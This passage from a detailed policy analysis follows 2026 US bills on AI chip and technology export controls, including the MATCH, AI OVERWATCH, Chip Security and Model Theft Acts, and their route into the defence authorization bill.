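Even the June text is very broad. Researchers routinely order short strands of DNA called primers, often about 20 letters long, to copy or detect a gene. The bill sets no minimum length and does not distinguish a harmless primer from a valuable drug design, so ordering primers from a Chinese supplier could require a licence from BIS, which is already struggling with its backlog. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, made a narrower proposal in April 2025. According to Mayer Brown, the commission asked Congress to consider China-wide controls on "specific, highly sophisticated" items that would be dangerous in military use.

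The bill also covers genetic sequence data but not physical samples. If other export rules allowed it, the Boston company could post a vial of its RNA to Shanghai without a licence under this bill, and a laboratory there could read the sequence.

Supporters say the files reveal American research to a country that requires its companies to help the military. The better argument for a licence is that a company choosing a cheap supplier has little reason to consider what the Chinese military could learn from its designs, even if it already has every reason to protect them for its own benefit.

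The committee's summary does not name the 14 members who voted against the bill or give their reasons. If the day's two 25–19 votes followed party lines, at least five Democrats were among the bill's 30 supporters. Meeks, who complained of too little consultation on technically complex bills, also argued that Congress should not write "sweeping or overly detailed technological requirements", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats. He did not mention H.R. 6624, but the objection fits it well. Davidson replaced the bill's text at the markup, so the version the 14 members opposed may already have included some of the later exceptions.

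### The "foreign person" gap

Export rules generally treat a company formed under American law as American, even if a Chinese company owns all of it. H.R. 6331, sponsored by Ohio Republican Max Miller, addresses this problem.

Suppose a Shanghai chipmaker opens a subsidiary in California, and the subsidiary buys the technical drawings for a controlled etching machine. The drawings stay in the United States and the buyer is not a "foreign person", so the seller generally needs no licence unless it knows that the buyer plans to send them abroad. The subsidiary's American engineers can then study the drawings, but they would need a licence to email them to Shanghai, because that is an export. BIS would have had no chance to examine the buyer before the sale, and it could act on an unlicensed email only if it found out about it.

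According to its official title, the bill would "modify certain definitions" in ECRA. The day before the markup, however, FDD Action described it as requiring the BIS office that deals with foreign technology in American networks and products to study this gap. The office would also assess the risks from internet-connected technology that foreign adversaries control inside the United States. The committee approved a replacement text from Miller.

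Starting with a study is sensible because a simple change to the definition could affect many ordinary businesses. The Chinese carmaker Geely controls Volvo Cars, which has a factory in South Carolina. If Congress treated every Chinese-owned company as foreign, American suppliers might need licences to share controlled manufacturing technology with that factory. A narrower rule could cover only the most sensitive technology, or only subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List. Until the definition changes, the Shanghai chipmaker could keep buying through California.

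### Diplomacy without a deadline

Huizenga's H.R. 6058, the STRIDE Act, would direct the Secretary of State to persuade allies to align their chip controls with American ones. FDD Action reports that the talks would cover chipmaking machines, design software, intellectual property transfers and technical help. The secretary would report to Congress every quarter.

Unlike the MATCH Act, the bill would not extend American controls to allies that refused, which probably explains why nobody voted against it. The Dutch government could therefore keep talking for years without changing its rules. Congress would at least learn from the quarterly reports which allies were doing so. Officials could also use the reports as evidence that diplomacy had failed, which the Senate version of the MATCH Act would require them to show before imposing controls on an ally's companies.

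### A report on whether the controls have worked

Greg Stanton, an Arizona Democrat, and Darrell Issa want the government to assess its existing chip controls. Their *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*, H.R. 8287, would give the State Department's intelligence bureau 360 days from enactment to write a public report, with a classified annex if necessary.

The bureau would list every American control on chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. For each, it would set out the original aim and the effects on China's military, chip industry and AI computing capacity. It would also estimate how much revenue American companies had lost and whether it went to allied or Chinese competitors. It would determine whether each control was still achieving its purpose, and identify any that had failed to constrain China while disproportionately harming American industry.

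State's analysts are a good choice to lead the work, because BIS would otherwise be judging its own rules. BIS would still help, and so would chip companies, which know the Chinese market well but want to sell to it.

The committee accepted one of Stanton's amendments to the bill and rejected another, 19–25. The House Foreign Affairs Committee summary identifies the rejected amendment only as number 75, and Stanton's statement after the vote doesn't mention it. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the version he proposed for the defence bill in June requires the same contents as the original bill, so it doesn't show what the amendment would have added either.

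### Evidence on how far the controls have slowed Chinese AI

The policy that the bureau would assess has changed several times. The government tightened the controls repeatedly from October 2022 to January 2025, and the second Trump administration began using them as leverage in trade talks, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). In August 2025 the administration reversed its own ban on selling China two AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. A rule in January 2026 made it possible to sell China Nvidia's more powerful H200, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). In December 2025, Meeks had introduced a bill to prohibit such sales, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

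The best evidence that the controls have worked is China's limited supply of computing power. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than the millions Nvidia makes. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train its planned R2 model on Huawei chips, which suggests that the chips also had quality problems.

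Chinese developers have described the effects themselves. In a technical paper in December 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that its V3.2 model had narrower world knowledge than the best closed models because the company had used less computing power to train it. FDD Action says that Chinese founders have named access to computing, rather than money or engineers, as the main limit on their growth. DeepSeek's admission is more convincing because it was describing its own model's weaknesses in a technical paper, while a founder who wants the controls lifted might exaggerate.

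Critics of export controls point to the quality of Chinese models, but the two main examples don't clearly show that strict controls fail. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first American limits, and BIS did not ban it until October 2023, so DeepSeek benefited from a weakness in the early rules. Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched the most advanced American models in July 2026, but American officials accuse Moonshot of using banned chips and distilling Claude.

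DeepSeek's reported use of smuggled Blackwell chips also supports both sides. Huizenga opened a hearing on enforcement with that report, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026). If the report is true, the ban did not keep the chips out of China. But a lab would be unlikely to seek out smuggled chips if Chinese ones were as good.

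The other main criticism is that the controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry. Rep. Greg Stanton argued in committee that China's drive for self-reliance had accelerated since 2022 and could make American controls irrelevant, according to his office's *Stanton-Led Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Nvidia would clearly benefit from ending the controls, but Chinese chipmakers do gain money and customers from the sales it loses.

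However, the Congressional Research Service notes in *U.S. Export Controls and China* that Chinese policy already sought self-reliance and restricted foreign companies' market access as domestic companies caught up. The controls may have sped up that policy, but even without them, Nvidia could not have counted on keeping its Chinese customers.

There is fairly strong evidence that the controls have left Chinese labs with less computing power than they wanted, but much weaker evidence about how far this has held back their models. Smuggled chips and distillation both reduce the effect of a shortage, but nobody outside the labs knows by how much.

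Stanton's report might not settle this. The bureau would have to assess China's computing capacity and recommend ways to stop diversion, but the bill does not require it to estimate how many chips reached China illegally or how much Chinese labs gained from distillation. Without those estimates, Congress could not easily tell a badly designed control from one that smugglers had evaded, and it might repeal a rule that only needed better enforcement.

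## How the bills moved from committee to the defence bill

The votes of 22 April did not change any law. Any of the 22 measures not enacted by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins, will expire, and their sponsors will have to start again.

According to press reports, congressional leaders had agreed by 6 December to put the MATCH Act in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, together with two chip bills that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved earlier in the year. Those reports did not mention the Model Theft Act.

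### Why sponsors turned to the NDAA

Most bills that win a committee vote never reach the floor, because leaders have little floor time and a few determined senators can use up much of it. But Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so a measure inside it gets a vote that it might never get alone. A president who dislikes the measure must also veto the whole bill to stop it.

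Sponsors who use the defence bill to pass a measure give up control over it. Leaders of the Armed Services Committees negotiate the final text, and they usually want agreement from the chairs of the committees that handle each subject. For export controls, those are House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, so either chair can keep a measure out without a public vote.

In October 2025 the Senate passed its version of the previous year's defence bill by 77 votes to 20 with the GAIN AI Act included, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The measure, from Indiana Republican Senator Jim Banks, would have required large chipmakers to serve American customers before foreign ones. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and that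 it was not in the final law.

A different China measure, the FIGHT China Act, did become law in the same NDAA, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The act concerns American investment in Chinese technology. In the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025), Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, claimed the act as one of its successes. The two cases suggested that a Senate vote would not protect a chip bill but that Scott's support might, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

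### The amendments that the House did not debate

The leaders of the House Armed Services Committee released drafts of the House bill, H.R. 8800, on 26 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. After the committee approved the bill, the House Rules Committee published it as Rules Committee Print 119–33. Members had until 18 June to submit amendments to the Rules Committee, which decides which ones the whole House may debate.

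Sponsors of at least nine of the April bills tried to add them to the defence bill by amendment. Huizenga's amendment, dated 16 June, would have added the Model Theft Act to the end of the defence bill as a separate division, according to the U.S. House text. Baumgartner submitted the MATCH Act in the same way.

On 30 June the House rejected the Rules Committee's terms for debating the defence bill, by 198 votes to 224. Members accepted a second set on 21 July by 214 to 211, according to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026). The House had passed the bill by 23 July, when the House Republican Conference announced the result in *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

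The Rules Committee allowed debate on more than 300 amendments and blocked hundreds of others, according to E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*. At least four of the April bills were among those it blocked:

- H.R. 8289, on faster licensing decisions;
- H.R. 8285, on rival licence applicants;
- H.R. 8287, on a report about the effects of chip controls;
- H.R. 4505, on more export control officers abroad.

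The April bills may have been kept out of the floor debate on the defence bill because they have little to do with the armed forces. They mostly give work to Commerce and State, while several China amendments that did reach the floor concerned the Defense Department directly. One required an audit of the department's dependence on Chinese materials, and another restricted its contracts with companies that disclose software flaws early to organizations in countries of concern. Opposition to the bills' contents is unlikely to be the main reason, because nobody on the Foreign Affairs Committee had voted against the first three, as Meeks and Stanton both mentioned in their summaries for the Rules Committee.

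The Rules Committee probably didn't allow a vote on Huizenga's amendment, though this is unconfirmed. The Model Theft Act also gives its main duties to Commerce, and senators introduced their own version as a separate bill in August, which would have been less pressing if the House had just passed the Act. The Act would also likely have come up in the final negotiations if the House had adopted it, but accounts of those talks focus on the three chip bills.

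The Act gained support outside Congress on 30 June, the day the first set of debate terms failed. FDD Action (2026) endorsed it for closing a loophole that lets China get round chip controls by distilling American models "instead of training its own". That contrast is overstated, because distillation also involves training a model.

### Three chip bills in the Senate text

In mid-July, the managers of the Senate's defence bill, S. 4784, agreed to put three chip bills into the manager's amendment, a large package of changes that a bill's leaders settle in advance. The three were the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act; the Model Theft Act was not among them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three chip bills with bipartisan support, according to a press report republished in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026).

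The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House committee approved in January, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and equally powerful chips to China and other countries of concern. Banks leads the Senate version, which shortened the ban from two years to 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to Faisal. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed further language on Chinese companies that use advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres.

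The administration already keeps Blackwells from China, so Banks could present the bill as one that "codifies President Trump's restrictions" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). But Trump can now offer China Blackwells as part of a trade deal, and the Act would prevent him from doing so until the ban ended. If the Act took effect on 1 January 2027, an 18-month ban would last until July 2028, leaving Trump about six months in office to approve sales. A two-year ban would have covered nearly all of his remaining term.

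Congress may find it hard to block a licence during the 30-day review. It has a similar power over large arms sales, but can stop one only by passing a resolution, which the president can veto. If the chip procedure works the same way, opponents of a licence would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. The review would still give them a chance to object before the chips were exported.

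The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. The House committee approved it 42–0 in March, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version. The bill would require advanced chips to have a location-tracking mechanism and exporters to notify the government if a chip was diverted or tampered with, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). By December, the text reportedly called for either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

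One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,500 kilometres away. This gives only a rough area, but that is often enough to tell Malaysia from northern China. A smuggler could keep the chip offline, but a chip that stopped replying would arouse suspicion.

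The choice between tracking and inventory checks could matter a great deal, because an inventory check based on serial numbers might have missed the relabelled dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Tracking by timed signal would have exposed them, since a dummy has no working chip to respond.

Supporters welcomed the Senate's decision, and Rocco called it "a major step forward" in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. But the Senate had not voted on the amendment, and on 14 July Democrats voted against starting debate on the defence bill because of its cost and their opposition to the Iran war. In late September the bill was still stuck, with no progress expected until after the November elections.

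### Industry, the White House and Beijing

Technology companies lobbied hard against the three bills. On 3 September, groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the NDAA. The groups argued that foreign customers would trust American products less if they thought Washington controlled them, and that the MATCH Act would harm American diplomacy. Roll Call, citing Axios, described Anthropic as a notable exception to the industry's opposition.

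The concern about trust is reasonable, since a cloud company in Europe or the Gulf may not want a foreign government tracking its processors. But Nvidia weakened the argument on 30 November, when it said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors for US government audits. Foreign customers' processors would therefore be tracked with or without a mandate from Congress, though the customers may still prefer a supplier's own system.

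Nvidia has said that the Chinese military has not bought its chips and that the licences granted in May for the older H200 have attracted little interest, according to Roll Call. In the second quarter, H200 sales in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, so the AI OVERWATCH Act would probably cost Nvidia little at first. The company has more to lose if it expects this president or a future one to reopen the Chinese market.

 

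Some conservatives opposed adding the controls to the defence bill at all. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued for a defence bill that would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry. In Washington, a "clean" bill usually means one without unrelated additions.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted Congress to finish the defence bill. In its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the Chamber supported a House provision that would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act through 2035. The law is due to expire in December 2026, which would end the limited antitrust protection it gives AI companies.

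As of July, the White House had not stated a view on the three bills. In September a spokesperson, Kush Desai, defended Trump's record without endorsing or opposing them, telling Roll Call that the president had "implemented the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". This was a less hostile position than a year earlier, when the administration helped Nvidia defeat the GAIN AI Act.

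Beijing objected as soon as the bills joined the Senate text. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described the move as a new escalation in the two countries' technology rivalry. According to Roll Call, the Chinese government warned that such measures would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order". China has an interest in keeping its access to the technology, but its point about supply chains has some merit for the MATCH Act, which would affect American, Dutch and Japanese companies.

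### The meetings between Trump and Xi

Trump's diplomacy with Xi Jinping gave the administration a reason to wait, but it also gave Congress a reason to act. The administration licensed H200 sales in May, the month Trump had planned to visit Beijing. Senate Democrats used Xi's visit to Washington in September to demand votes on the chip bills. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, argued that Congress should set the policy by law and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, should be "nowhere near the negotiating table".

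Schumer also pointed out that Trump could restrict exports immediately without a new law. The bills therefore matter most as limits on the president. A president can bargain with controls he can lift on his own, but Chinese buyers and American allies can't count on those controls to last.

The summit did not produce a lasting freeze on new controls. The Commerce Department's licensing rule on Chinese companies' remote use of American chips took effect on 19 November, and the Megaspeed listings came within a week. The administration may have waited for Xi to go home, but the dates alone don't prove it.

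The rule partly overlaps with McCormick's language in the AI OVERWATCH Act. A ban on sales to China would not stop a Chinese lab from renting Blackwells in Malaysia, because the lab never imports a chip. The November rule was quicker than legislation, but the department could withdraw it just as quickly, perhaps in return for a Chinese concession. Removing a similar restriction written into law would require another act of Congress.

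### Senate counterparts and newer distillation bills

While the defence bill was stuck, senators took up more of the April package. At least seven of the 22 measures now have a Senate counterpart. These include the MATCH Act, Davidson's synthetic-biology bill, and four bills on model theft, higher fines, the ten-year limit for bringing cases, and the private letters that BIS sends to exporters. Senators introduced their versions of the model-theft and ten-year-limit bills in August.

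The seventh, the whistleblower bill that the Senate passed in May, has advanced furthest as a standalone bill. The House could send it to the president by passing the same text, but that would mean accepting its weaker guarantee of payment to informants. If the House changed the text, the bill would have to return to the Senate.

None of the 22 April bills is known to have passed the House on its own. Two close predecessors, Wagner's bill on Entity List votes and McCormick's on licence disputes, passed that way in 2024, but neither became law. A House vote in the last weeks of 2026 would therefore achieve little unless the Senate acted almost immediately.

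Two newer bills, the Schiff–Banks antitrust bill of July and the AI Cyber Defense Act of October, deal with distillation without punishing foreign labs. They could work alongside the Model Theft Act, but a cautious Congress could also choose them instead, as milder options. Neither is known to have had a committee vote.

### Huang's testimony and Scott's decision

Republican support for tighter controls grew in November. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described a bipartisan "eruption of anti-Nvidia sentiment" in Congress.

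Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December and acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against his earlier bill and then claiming to support it. According to Faisal, Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. Warren, who backs all three chip bills, summed up the Chip Security Act by saying that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged".

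Scott's support became public the same day. Politico reported that he had "for the first time signaled his support" for the chip bills, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). According to Faisal, who draws on Bloomberg's reporting, House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills and needed only Scott's approval, which he gave shortly before the hearing began. Huang's answers at the hearing therefore can't have persuaded him, although the weeks of anger at Nvidia may have.

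The negotiators seem to have combined the two versions of the MATCH Act. Allies would have 150 days to match American controls, as in the Senate bill, instead of the House committee's 240. The servicing rules are closer to the House text. ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. How much this helps ASML depends on how often Washington grants permission.

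ASML also has less to lose now, because it expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, down from nearly a third in 2025. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal, yet it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. The three bills mainly target more powerful chips, so much of that business might continue.

On 6 December Banks's office released remarks urging the Senate to pass the defence bill without delay. Banks described export controls by McCormick, Cotton and Ricketts as "baked into that bill", according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). His remarks support the reports of an agreement, though he is not a neutral source.

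Banks also claimed that over 60 per cent of Americans opposed sending the most advanced chips to China. The survey he cited gives slightly weaker support. Asked directly about strict limits on such sales, 57 per cent of respondents were in favour and 36 per cent against. A larger share, 64 per cent, wanted chip trade policy to prioritise preventing a Chinese military advantage over American companies' freedom to sell abroad.

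Bloomberg expected the final text within days of Scott's decision. Leaders can change the text until they publish it, and both chambers must still pass it before Trump can sign it into law.

### Where each bill stood on 6 December 2026

In the table, "none known" means no vote or counterpart has been confirmed. "Not mentioned" means Faisal's account of the agreement does not include the measure, which could still appear in the published text.

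| Measure | House | Senate | Final defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) | Approved in committee; result of June amendment unconfirmed | Counterpart introduced; in July's manager's amendment | Reportedly included |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Approved in committee in January | In July's manager's amendment | Reportedly included |
| Chip Security Act | Approved in committee in March | In July's manager's amendment | Reportedly included |
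| Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Approved in committee; result of June amendment unconfirmed | BLADE Act introduced in August | Not mentioned |
| Whistleblower awards (H.R. 6322) | Approved in committee; result of June amendment unconfirmed | Passed its own bill on 20 May | Not mentioned |
| BIS letters and licensing (H.R. 8284) | Approved in committee; result of June amendment unconfirmed | Counterpart introduced | Not mentioned |
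| Ten-year limit (H.R. 8202) and higher fines (H.R. 5853) | Approved in committee; no floor vote known | Counterparts introduced | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic-biology data (H.R. 6624) | Approved in committee; no floor vote known | Counterpart introduced | Not mentioned |
| H.R. 8289, 8285, 8287 and 4505 | Approved in committee; defence-bill amendments blocked | None known | Not mentioned |
| AI exports (H.R. 6996) | Approved in committee; result of June amendment unconfirmed | None known | Not mentioned |
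| The other ten April bills | Approved in committee; no floor vote known | None known | Not mentioned |
| Schiff–Banks antitrust bill | None known | Introduced in July | Not mentioned |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Introduced in October | None known | Not mentioned |
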